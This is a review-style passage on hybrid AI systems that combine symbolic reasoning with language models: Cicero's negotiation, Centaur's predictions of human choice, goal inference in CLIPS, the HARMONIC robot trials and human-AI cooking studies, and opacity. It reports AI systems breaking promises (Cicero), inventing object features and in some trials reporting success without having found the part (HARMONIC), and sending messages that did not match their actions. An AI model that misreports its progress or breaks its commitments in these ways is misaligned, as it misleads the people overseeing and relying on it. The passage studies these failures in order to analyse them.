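Cicero's high score could have come from good tactics rather than good negotiation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 24 new games between people and copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong.

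People were better than Cicero at changing other players' minds. Players entered their planned moves before each negotiation, so the researchers could see when a suggestion changed those plans. Suggestions from people succeeded with other people 21.1% of the time, and Cicero's succeeded 10.9% of the time. In separate games among seven copies of Cicero, letting some of them talk made almost no difference to how much territory they won.

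Players also suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from people. Yet an automatic detector found that Cicero broke commitments to people in only 0.76% of its messages, compared with 1.5% for messages between people. These rates are rough because only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real. Players knew that some opponents were programs, which may have made them more suspicious. But Cicero could break a promise without having lied when making it, because it recalculated its intent after every message and played the latest one.

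### Training a language model on ACT-R's decisions

LLM-ACTR uses a symbolic model of human thinking to train the language model itself, whereas Cicero kept its planner outside the language model. *Cognitive LLMs* (Wu, Oltramari and colleagues, 2024) uses the cognitive architecture ACT-R to simulate a plant manager who must speed up a production line. Pre-assembly takes 40 seconds and assembly takes 44, and the manager must cut four seconds from one of them while causing as few extra defects as possible.

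The ACT-R model has 18 rules and three strategies: novice, intermediate and expert. After each decision, a reward or penalty based on the cost changes how likely the model is to use the same strategy again. Over 15 or 16 decisions, it usually progresses from novice to expert.

ACT-R's trace of a single decision can run to a huge number of lines, as it may record a step every five milliseconds. For the main experiment, Wu and colleagues kept only the outcome, coded as 0 for pre-assembly and 1 for assembly. They gave Llama 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, a description of each problem and trained it to predict the outcome, using 2,012 simulated decisions in all. On decisions held back from training, the results were:

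| Model | Correct predictions | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | 0.693 |
| Llama 2 before training | 36% | 1.133 |
| LLM-ACTR | 66% | 0.653 |

The misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual choice, averaged over all choices. A misfit of *m* corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-m}$, so LLM-ACTR gave the actual choice a probability of about 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The jump from 36% to 66% is also smaller than it looks, because with only two options, reversing the untrained model's predictions would have been right 64% of the time.

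Very little of ACT-R's reasoning transferred to the language model. When Wu and colleagues used Llama's internal representation of a problem to predict the decision alone, accuracy was 64%, but it fell to 42% when they predicted the strategy as well. Adding a compressed version of the full traces brought no significant improvement.

Every "correct" answer was a decision by the ACT-R model, so none of these figures measures how well the language model fits human choices. If the ACT-R model misrepresents plant managers, a language model that copies it perfectly will misrepresent them too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their ACT-R model still needs detailed human data.

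In later work, the language model instead writes the symbolic model. *NL2CA* (2025) describes a system that turns written accounts of human experience into if-then rules for a cognitive agent, which drives in a simulator. Another system, GeCCo, has a language model write cognitive models as short programs. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that these programs matched or exceeded both the best handmade models and Centaur, a purely neural model of human choice. This approach seems more promising than LLM-ACTR's because people can read the resulting program and test it directly against human choices.

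### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model with no symbolic part. The researchers made it by training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, all written out as text. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The training counted only errors in predicting the participants' choices, so Centaur did not have to learn to reproduce the instructions.

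Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choices of people it had not trained on, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' own models of the tasks (misfits of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56). It did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments unlike any it had trained on, including one with logic problems from a law school admission test.

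The comparison is somewhat unfair to psychologists' models, because researchers usually fit such a model to each person separately, and here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Still, Centaur's results are much better evidence of human-likeness than LLM-ACTR's, because the choices it predicted came from people.

### Predicting a choice and making one

A model can predict people well without behaving like them. Suppose a person plays one slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and switches to another for the next 50 plays. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the program makes its own choices, it will never switch machines.

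Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a task like this, in which the better machine changed halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices well, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. A simple learning formula simulated the participants in this test, so it provides less evidence about people than the team's other two tests.

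One of those tests used the horizon task, where people explore more if they have six choices left than if they have one. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often it chose the better slot machine, and found that the number of choices left did not affect this as it does in people. The two teams used different measures, so it is unclear how far their results conflict. In the remaining test, a card-sorting task on which Centaur had not trained, it made many more errors than people do, and a model designed for the task did better at both predicting people's choices and playing.

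Other critics suspected that Centaur mostly extrapolates from a person's earlier choices and ignores the task. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then hid the content of the stimuli and feedback. The models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance. So these models do use the task, though this is less certain for Centaur itself. Size hardly mattered for familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur. But in 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 did better than the best model without such training.

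*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people choose. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that similar outputs don't show that similar processes produced them. Both objections are right about Centaur as a theory of the mind. They matter less to someone who only wants a program to choose as people do, unless the program is used in situations unlike its training data, where a correct mechanism would still apply but a learned pattern may not. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), Zhu, Xie and colleagues try to supply such a mechanism by rewarding a model for verbal reasoning that leads to correct predictions of risky choices. That reasoning may predict a choice without describing how the person made it.

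Language models in commercial products probably start further from human behaviour than the raw models they are built from. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using a larger collection of data from 208,021 participants. The assistants nearly always predicted people worse. The effect was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely changed how well it predicted that person.

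### Simulated societies

Social scientists simulate whole groups, such as farmers in a drought, and want the simulated people to make human-like choices. Traditionally they use an agent-based model, a program that simulates many individuals with explicit rules and records what the group does. In a hybrid, a language model makes some of the individuals' decisions and the program limits what those decisions can do. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, review such simulations and sketch one about irrigation, which they have not built.

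Their sketch relies on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains what people intend to do by three factors. The language model never decides whether to irrigate. It only gives each farmer a score between 0 and 1 for attitude (*A*), for social norms (*S*) and for the feeling of being able to act (*P*). The program then calculates the intention

$$I = w_A A + w_S S + w_P P$$

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A farmer who fears for the crop has an attitude score of 0.8, but the neighbours are obeying the restrictions, so the norm score is 0.4. With a score of 0.5 for the third factor, the intention is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.62. If the crop needs 100 cubic metres of water, the farmer tries to take 62. The program checks this against the legal quota and the water left in the pond, and if only 50 cubic metres are available, the farmer gets 50.

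This design makes the assumptions visible, so researchers can compare the scores with surveys of real farmers and the weights with the farmers' recorded water use. But the formula is a guess, as Taillandier and colleagues point out, and the checks only ensure that a decision is possible, not that a farmer would make it.

A simulation can make each individual plausible and still get the group wrong. In a threshold model of the kind that the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978, each person acts once a certain number of others have. Suppose 100 farmers face an irrigation ban, and their thresholds for breaking it run from 0 to 99. The first farmer irrigates, which prompts the second, then the third, until all 100 have broken the ban. If a language model instead gives every farmer the average threshold, about 50, nobody goes first and the ban holds, even though each simulated farmer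 is believable and the average is right.

Language models seem to understate the differences between people. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) reports on a version of Centaur that uses a person's behaviour in one task to predict their choices in another. In a slot-machine task, its predictions of how much reward each person would miss correlated strongly with the real figures (r = 0.84) but varied less from person to person. Taillandier and colleagues cite studies in which simulated people with different descriptions drifted towards the same polite, agreeable character. In a simulated society, this drift could be mistaken for consensus.

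A hybrid can also make weak assumptions about behaviour look stronger than they are, which Taillandier and colleagues call "physics washing". For example, an accurate model of rivers and soil can make simulated farmers seem credible even though nobody has checked their decisions. Taillandier and colleagues propose replacing the language model with a simple rule based on the same data and running the simulation again. If the group results are equivalent, the language model has added nothing to the explanation. They report no results from this test, so it is unknown how many existing simulations would pass.

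### Copying people's errors

A system that chooses exactly as people do will also make their mistakes. Wu and colleagues' simulated managers begin as novices who make costly decisions, so a language model that matched them perfectly would sometimes make costly decisions too. Records of the airline's clerks would include miscounted hours and perhaps favours for the customers who complained most forcefully.

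Training models to give correct answers tends to make them less human-like. Binz and colleagues found in their 2026 comparison that turning models into assistants reduced their human-likeness most in language and reasoning experiments. They suggest that people reason with rules of thumb, which models first learn from human text but later training replaces with correct answers. Where people make systematic errors, no system can be both fully human-like and always right. Which matters more depends on the use. A simulated patient for training psychiatrists should have human failings, but a program that calculates doses should always be right.

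Cicero's designers dealt with this by keeping human errors in its forecasts of other players while letting its own moves depart from human play. An airline could similarly use a model like Centaur to predict how customers will react to a refusal, and a fixed rule to decide whom to refuse.

This works if people's departures from the best act are mistakes, but a clerk may also depart from what the airline wants out of kindness, for example by telling a passenger about a payment it would rather not mention. In the choice rule, $\tau$ measures only how often clerks depart from the best act, and the designer chooses what $u$ includes. If $u$ includes only the airline's costs, a small λ will remove the clerks' kindness along with their errors.

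## Can a hybrid respond to what its human partner does?

A system that can predict what most people would do may still be a poor partner if it doesn't adjust to the person it is working with. In a shared task, people rarely state their goals in full. Someone who has just put three plates on a table and asks "Could you get the forks and knives?" expects three of each. The request doesn't include the number, so a responsive assistant has to infer it from the plates.

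### Inferring a goal from acts and words

The plates are a test case from Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Their hybrid, CLIPS, uses inverse planning, which reverses ordinary planning by starting from the acts and working out which goal would make them sensible. CLIPS also takes account of what the person says:

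$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{acts, words}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \; P(\text{acts} \mid \text{goal}) \; P(\text{words} \mid \text{acts, goal})$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly used a grid puzzle in which a person wants one of four gems. Doors block the way to many of the gems, and each door needs a key of the same colour. A robot can help by fetching keys or opening doors.

Suppose there are only two gems, yellow and blue, and the person is equally likely to want either. They walk left, which has a probability of 0.8 if they want the yellow gem and 0.2 if they want the blue one. Then they ask for a red key, which has a probability of 0.3 if they want yellow and 0.6 if they want blue. Yellow scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12, and blue scores 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06. Dividing each score by their sum gives yellow a probability of 0.67 and blue 0.33. The request alone would have given yellow 0.33 and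 blue 0.67.

A symbolic planner supplies the probabilities of the acts. For each goal, it estimates the cost $Q(a)$ of getting there if the next act is *a*, and it assumes that people usually choose cheaper acts:

$$P(a \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-\beta Q(b)}}$$

The number β sets how reliably people choose the act that takes the fewest steps. If β is 1 and the person can only go left or right, going left has a probability of 0.8 when it takes about 1.4 fewer steps.

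The planner and the language model both help interpret what the person says. The planner makes a plan for both partners and picks a few steps that the person might mention, written as formal commands such as "hand over a key that is red". The language model then estimates how likely someone is to phrase each command in the words the person used. It never chooses the goal or the robot's next action.

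The robot's own actions don't count as evidence about the goal. If they did, a robot that had done nothing so far might treat its own inaction as a sign that the person didn't need help.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the best one for the most likely goal. Suppose that fetching the red key would leave 4 steps to the yellow gem but 12 to the blue one, while opening a central door would leave 6 steps to either. Fetching the key would leave an average of 0.67 × 4 + 0.33 × 12, or about 6.7 steps, so the robot opens the door.

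### How well CLIPS inferred goals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and 25 household tasks, such as setting a table. They compared it with versions that used only the person's words or only the person's actions, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. The table shows the average probability each system assigned to the true goal.

| | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
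|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Acts only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| Human observers | 0.67 | – |

The 100 human observers watched the gem puzzles online, guessed the goal and chose how the robot should help. Their average answers correlated with CLIPS's inferences about the goal (r = 0.93) and its choices of help (r = 0.96). GPT-4V did little better than a random guess among four gems. It was given only one image of each puzzle, so it may have failed partly because it misread the layout, and its result is weak evidence about current models.

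After the robot had inferred the goal, it completed each task with a simulated person rather than a real one. Tasks took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps with the other methods as with CLIPS. This test probably favours CLIPS, because the simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes people follow, whereas a real person might change their mind or forget a key.

CLIPS also needs a complete list of possible goals, and the researchers decided by hand which kinds of steps a person might mention. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a more flexible system, in which a language model proposes the hypotheses and estimates every probability in the calculation. However, the probability that someone who wants the yellow gem goes left then comes from the language model instead of a planner whose calculations people can check.

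### Noticing that an instruction is unclear

A language model may also respond better if its prompt tells it to look for faults in an instruction. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, tried this with GPT-4 on 25 of the gem puzzles. They took their norms from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who argued that conversation works because speakers cooperate by giving enough information, saying what is true, staying relevant and avoiding ambiguity.

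The prompt required GPT-4 to check each instruction for a breach of these norms before responding. If the person asked for a green key and there was none, GPT-4 should say so and offer the keys that existed. If an instruction was merely incomplete, it should use the layout to work out the missing details.

Saad and colleagues wrote 55 instructions, 35 of which were unclear in some way. With the norms, GPT-4's task accuracy was 95% and its replies averaged 228 characters, compared with 75% and 401 characters without them. In one puzzle, two red doors blocked the way to the gem, and the person asked, "Can you pass me the red keys?" GPT-4 fetched two keys with the norms but only one without them.

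These results come from written instructions, not live partners, and the first author scored the answers. Only the prompt with norms made GPT-4 diagnose each instruction before answering, so perhaps any checklist would have helped as much as Grice's. The norms also led GPT-4 to wrongly class three of the 20 clear instructions as incomplete. The norms were only in the prompt, so no program enforced them.

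The two designs also treat ambiguity differently. If a person asks for "a red door" to be opened and there are two, Saad and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to ask which one. CLIPS can often infer which one from where the person is heading, which avoids a question but risks opening the wrong door.

### When to ask and when to act

A robot can use an explicit rule to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built one into BALI, a system for a robot that helps someone cook. A language model proposes dishes that the person may have in mind and scores how well each fits their words and acts. The robot asks a question if

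$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) \;>\; C(t)\,\log n$$

The left-hand side is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if the robot is certain of the dish and reaches its maximum, log *n*, if all *n* dishes are equally likely. The penalty for interrupting, $C(t)$, is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so that the robot does not ask too often. For two dishes with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, the entropy is 0.64 and log 2 is 0.69, so the robot asks if $C(t)$ is below about 0.92.

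Ghose and colleagues found that BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only words or only actions. They evaluated it in simulated cooking and in a proof of concept with a real robot.

Entropy measures how unsure the robot is, but not how much the answer matters. If the cook may want pasta with red or white sauce, the robot can boil the water either way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the expected value of asking with that of acting. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose what the user may want, simulate the user's answers and estimate how good each outcome would be. It asks only if asking has the higher expected value.

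Suppose the right help is worth 1, the wrong help is worth 0, and the assistant is 67% sure what the user wants. Acting immediately is worth 0.67. If an answer would settle the matter and the inconvenience of being asked reduces the value by *c*, asking is worth 1 − *c*, so the assistant should ask if *c* is below 0.33. If the user can fully correct a mistake afterwards, and doing so reduces the value by *k*, acting first is worth 1 − 0.33*k*. Asking is then better only if *c* is less than about a third of *k*. A robot unsure which fork to bring should probably just bring one, but an airline's agent unsure which flight to cancel should ask.

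In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test on household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Models that reasoned without REVOIR's explicit comparison asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how real people would react to the questions.

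### HARMONIC: a robot that checks before it fetches

An assistant can also ask a question because it lacks a fact its plan requires. *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes HARMONIC, a robot system with two layers. The lower layer controls movement, and the upper layer, normally a symbolic agent called OntoAgent, decides what to do. Researchers can replace OntoAgent with a language model without changing anything else.

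In their scenario, a ship's mechanic called Daniel tells the robot that the engine is overheating. OntoAgent turns his sentence into a structured record and searches its stored knowledge for causes of overheating. It finds two, a blocked pipe and a faulty thermostat, and reports them as equally likely. It then finds in the maintenance log that the thermostat is old, and Daniel asks it to fetch a new one.

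One precondition of OntoAgent's plan for fetching things is knowing what the object looks like. OntoAgent compares the plan's preconditions with its record of the situation and finds that this information is missing, which activates a second plan for asking a teammate. Before the robot moves, OntoAgent asks Daniel to describe the thermostat. It already has the thermostat's location in its memory of past events.

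Oruganti and colleagues then replaced OntoAgent with six language models in turn: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model attempted the task five times with only its own knowledge. It then made five more attempts with a tool that could retrieve OntoAgent's procedures, rewritten in plain English. The fetching procedure stated that the robot must know the object's features and location before it acts. The 60 trials gave these results:

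| | OntoAgent | Models alone | Models with procedures available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking the part's features and location | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the part | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Proposed causes before reading the log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Chose the right search command | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

Two commands could send the robot to the storeroom. One made it scan for the part as it drove and stop automatically when it detected the part. The other made it follow a stored route, and the upper layer had to notice the part and order a stop. The language models were too slow for that, so the robot drove past the part. None of the 15 trials that began with the wrong command recovered. In seven of them the model got stuck in a loop, and in four it reported success without having found the part.

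A model could retrieve a procedure without following it. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the fetching procedure in four of its five trials and followed it in none. With the procedures available, models expressed uncertainty about their diagnosis in 93% of trials, up from 43% without them, but they made about as many unsupported claims (1.6 per trial, compared with 1.4).

### What the HARMONIC trials leave open

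Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the models fail because of their architecture, not because they lack knowledge, and that a symbolic agent should keep authority over decisions. The trials do show that a written procedure cannot replace a check that always runs, but they are weak evidence for ranking symbolic agents and language models in general.

The measures came from OntoAgent's own design, and its recorded run was the reference for judging the models, so its perfect scores are not an independent result. A model counted as doing worse if it read the maintenance log before proposing a cause, although a human mechanic might sensibly start with the log.

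Acting early was not always harmful either. With the procedures available, models acted prematurely in 18 of 30 trials and completed the task in 25, so they did both in at least 13. But on a ship with several similar thermostats, Daniel could get the wrong part if a model acted early.

The models also did not all have the same knowledge in practice, because each got the procedures only if it called the retrieval tool. GPT-5 Mini never retrieved either procedure. The reduction in premature action came mainly from three of the six models, so the size of the problem depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, improved most, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro did not improve.

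Testing another hybrid could have distinguished between these explanations. A few lines of code could reject the search command until the part's features are recorded, and prompt the model to ask Daniel. Oruganti and colleagues object that adding such checks one by one rebuilds a cognitive architecture. That may be true, but they did not test how many checks this task would need.

The trials also used only one scenario, so they can't show how either system would respond to a mechanic who gave a vague description or changed his mind. OntoAgent asked its question because a required entry was empty. If Daniel had described the wrong thermostat, the entry would have been filled and the check would have passed.

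### Cooking with real players

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a person and a hybrid agent both use theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants or intends. In the study, 68 people played a cooking game with the hybrid, in which the two partners share a narrow kitchen and prepare burgers before the orders expire.

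A rule-based program handled the agent's routine work, and a conventional algorithm planned its path. A language model, GPT-4o mini, set urgent tasks at intervals. In one version, the model also summarised the player's habits and suggested how to adapt to them. For instance, if the player preferred to prepare ingredients, the agent could serve more burgers.

Each person played three games with each version and did not know which was which. The researchers also divided the players into four groups by who could send messages. Players pressed buttons to send preset messages, such as "We need" followed by an item, and the agent wrote short sentences. The table shows the average of each player's best score.

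| Who could send messages | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Player only | 176 | 169 |
| Agent only | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

Teams that could not exchange messages did best, and those with two-way messages did worst. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a significant effect of communication and suggest that messages distracted players from the cooking. Players said that sending messages added to their workload and that the agent's messages were hard to follow during the game. But nearly all the players who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, so the time spent sending them can't explain much of the difference. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, so the order of the middle groups is uncertain.

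The theory-of-mind module did not significantly change the scores. In an earlier test with a simulated partner, the agent had averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. That test had only ten games per version and the scores varied widely, so the advantage may have been due to chance. Real players may also have made up for the missing module by adapting to the agent.

The module did lead players to agree more strongly that the agent understood them, although the effect was fairly small (Cohen's *d* = 0.34, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium). They judged this mostly by what the agent did, for example whether it took on work that complemented theirs instead of repeating it.

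Some players who received messages noticed that these did not match the agent's actions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the language model's tendency to make things up. The design may also have contributed. A separate call to the language model wrote the messages using the game's history, the agent's beliefs about the player and general guidelines, but not the agent's next action. Nothing ensured that the agent would cook the beef after promising to. Cicero's designers reduced this problem by giving the language model the planned moves before it wrote a message.

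### Do better inferences about people help them?

Newer experiments also show a gap between inferring a person's state of mind and helping them. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to improve a language model's theory of mind, two using prompts and two using further training, on GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The methods improved scores on the usual tests, which ask multiple-choice questions about characters in a story.

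With simulated users, none of the methods produced a significant improvement in mathematics, coding or document editing, but some improved the ratings in conversations about emotional problems. Gong and colleagues then had 100 real people discuss a problem such as a job crisis and rank the models' replies. The improvements were often too subtle for them to notice. The methods changed only the language model, so the study doesn't show whether a symbolic planner would have made better use of the inferences.

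A system called Co-π-tree turns a prediction about the partner directly into an action. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write two sets of if-then rules for another version of the cooking game. One set predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. If a soup is ready and the rules predict that the partner will deliver it, the agent starts preparing onions for the next pot.

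A program runs the rules in practice games, and the language model revises those that caused problems. In the actual game, the agent uses only the finished rules. This cut the time per decision by 97% compared with two systems that consult a language model during play. People can also see which rule led to an action.

With simulated partners, Co-π-tree scored higher than all the earlier methods in eight of ten settings. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also tested it with human volunteers, but compared it only with two simpler versions of itself. One had no rules for predicting the partner. In the other, the language model wrote such rules first, but the rules for choosing an action did not use the prediction during play.

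With human partners, the full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens, although not every difference was statistically significant. With simulated partners, the version that did not use its prediction during play scored highest in six of the ten settings. Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that relying on a prediction works less well when the partner's actions are hard to interpret, as the simulated partners' actions may have been. If they had tested only with simulated partners, they might have chosen the version that worked less well with people.

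## Why does opacity stand in the way of mutual understanding?

The cooking agents tried to predict what their human partners would do next. The humans also had to predict the agents, since a player who expects the agent to deliver the soup loses time if it starts on the onions instead. Partners have mutual understanding when each knows enough about the other's goals, knowledge and likely next acts to coordinate. Opacity, the condition in which people cannot know or understand the steps by which a system reached its output, threatens the human's understanding of the agent. How serious the threat is depends on how much people need to know about a partner.

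### What joint work requires

Two people can both know a fact and still fail to coordinate, because neither knows that the other knows it. They need common ground, which is what partners know, and know that they both know. The psychologist Herbert Clark analyses it in *Common ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language* (1996). He imagines examining a shell on the beach with his son. Each sees the shell, and each sees that the other is looking at it too. Clark calls the scene a shared basis. In general, a fact *p* is common ground for a group if some basis *b* meets three conditions:

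1. Everyone in the group has the information that *b* holds.
2. *b* indicates to everyone that everyone has this information.
3. *b* indicates to everyone that *p*.

Many other theorists define common ground as an endless series: I know *p*, I know that you know *p*, I know that you know that I know *p*, and so on. Clark objects that no mind could hold such a series, since even for two people the number of statements doubles at each level. If common ground rests on a shared basis instead, the father and son only have to notice the scene.

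In a mutual understanding, both people's beliefs must have the same basis. Suppose a father and son both believe they have an understanding that the father will be home at six. If the father relies on a note that his son never read, and the son relies on a note that his father never received, their beliefs match only by luck.

A person and a language model both have the text of their conversation, but that text can still fail the second condition for a shared basis. In the HARMONIC trials, Claude Opus 4.6 usually retrieved the instructions for fetching an engine part but never followed them. A mechanic who saw the instructions in the conversation would have been wrong to assume that the model would act on them.

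People close such gaps through a process that Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. One partner presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Although Alan had spoken the question, he had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara understood him. Partners need to understand each other only well enough for their current purposes. They look for positive signs of understanding, such as a nod, continued attention or a fitting reply.

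A fitting reply is probably weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. A person who has misunderstood a question often gives an odd answer, but a model's training makes a fitting answer likely even when the system's next action won't match it. For example, some players noticed that the kitchen agent's messages didn't fit what it was doing.

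Philosophers ask what turns two people's separate acts into one shared activity. Strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they aren't walking together. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed an answer in 1992. As Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises it, the partners respond to each other, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds this up from what each person intends, using two people who plan to travel to Boston:

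- Each intends that they travel there together.
- Each intends this to come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of the car.
- Each intends that their separate plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does, other things being equal.
- All of this is largely out in the open.

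*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) turns ideas like these into requirements for machines. Partners must agree, usually tacitly, to work together and to repair misunderstandings. They must also be able to predict and redirect each other, and they must maintain common ground. Pilots of airliners at the time often could not predict their flight computers, and were left wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. An autopilot could also compensate for ice on a wing without any sign of trouble until it neared its limits, so the crew might take over too late.

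Klein and colleagues recommend letting people limit an agent's behaviour with explicit policies, because this makes the agent more predictable in whatever the policies cover. The airline's guardrail limits the model in this way, but people can't tell from it which permitted act the model will choose or what it will pursue next.

### Predicting an act and recognising a goal

People use two inferences to anticipate a partner, and a machine can support one while preventing the other. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) define them for a robot's movements in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the movement.

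Suppose a robot arm is about to reach for the left of two cups that stand close together, and an observer thinks both cups equally likely. The direct paths to the cups begin in almost the same way. If the observer gives the opening movement of the direct path a probability of 0.6 when the arm is going for the left cup and 0.5 when it is going for the right one, then after seeing this movement the observer should give the left cup a probability of 0.6/1.1, or 55%. A wide swing to the left is less predictable, because it is a strange way to reach for either cup, with a probability of perhaps 0.05 for the left and 0.005 for the right. But it is more legible, because an observer who sees it should give the left cup a probability of 0.05/0.055, or 91%.

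Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the two properties can conflict. Dragan later concluded in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that a robot with a human partner should plan its movements with an observer in mind, which a robot working alone doesn't need to do.

Guardrails can create the same conflict. Suppose one language model requests only the cancellations that the airline's policy allows, while another requests one whenever a customer complains loudly enough. A guardrail that blocks every forbidden cancellation makes both models more predictable. But a supervisor who looks only at the completed cancellations may then see much the same record from both, and can no longer tell how the models differ. The difference would show again once the models handled something the guardrail didn't cover, such as goodwill vouchers, though the supervisor could find it sooner in a log of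 blocked requests.

### Kinds of opacity

If a supervisor can't tell from a model's acts what it is pursuing, they might try to look inside it. Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguishes three obstacles to this, using examples such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or government may keep the workings secret. The person looking may lack the technical expertise to understand them. The computation itself may be of a kind and size that doesn't correspond to any human way of reasoning. Disclosure removes the first obstacle and education the second, but an expert with full access still faces the third.

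The philosopher Paul Humphreys makes a related distinction in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know everything about it at that time that bears on whether to trust the result. It is essentially opaque if they could never know all of this because of the kind of being they are. Opacity in this sense depends on the person as well as the process, so the same program can be opaque to a customer and clear to its programmer.

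Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person might have about a program. For the airline's cancellation rule, *functional* transparency means knowing the rule. *Structural* transparency means knowing how the code implements it, including whether the brackets are in the right place. *Run* transparency means knowing what happened in one run, with this customer's data on this machine. The 80 different texts about Richard Feynman show why run transparency matters. An engineer could have known the model and its code thoroughly without knowing that other people's requests were changing the output.

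All of Burrell's obstacles affect language models. Many companies keep their models' parameters and training data secret, and most users couldn't interpret them anyway. The third obstacle is the hardest. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, the model behind Centaur, and an expert can trace every step of its arithmetic. But the 70-billion-parameter version performs roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person who checked one per second would need over 4,000 years to check a single token, and still wouldn't know why the model produced it. Training set the parameters, so nobody wrote a rule that the arithmetic follows. Language models therefore lack even functional transparency, which is easy to get for the cancellation rule.

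A computation can also be understandable without making sense as a reason. *Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) takes this point from Selbst and Barocas, who distinguish systems that are too complex to understand from systems whose workings don't match anything people find meaningful. Suppose researchers established that a model had refused a customer because her message had punctuation typical of fraudulent messages. She could understand the explanation and still not see punctuation as a reason to refuse her.

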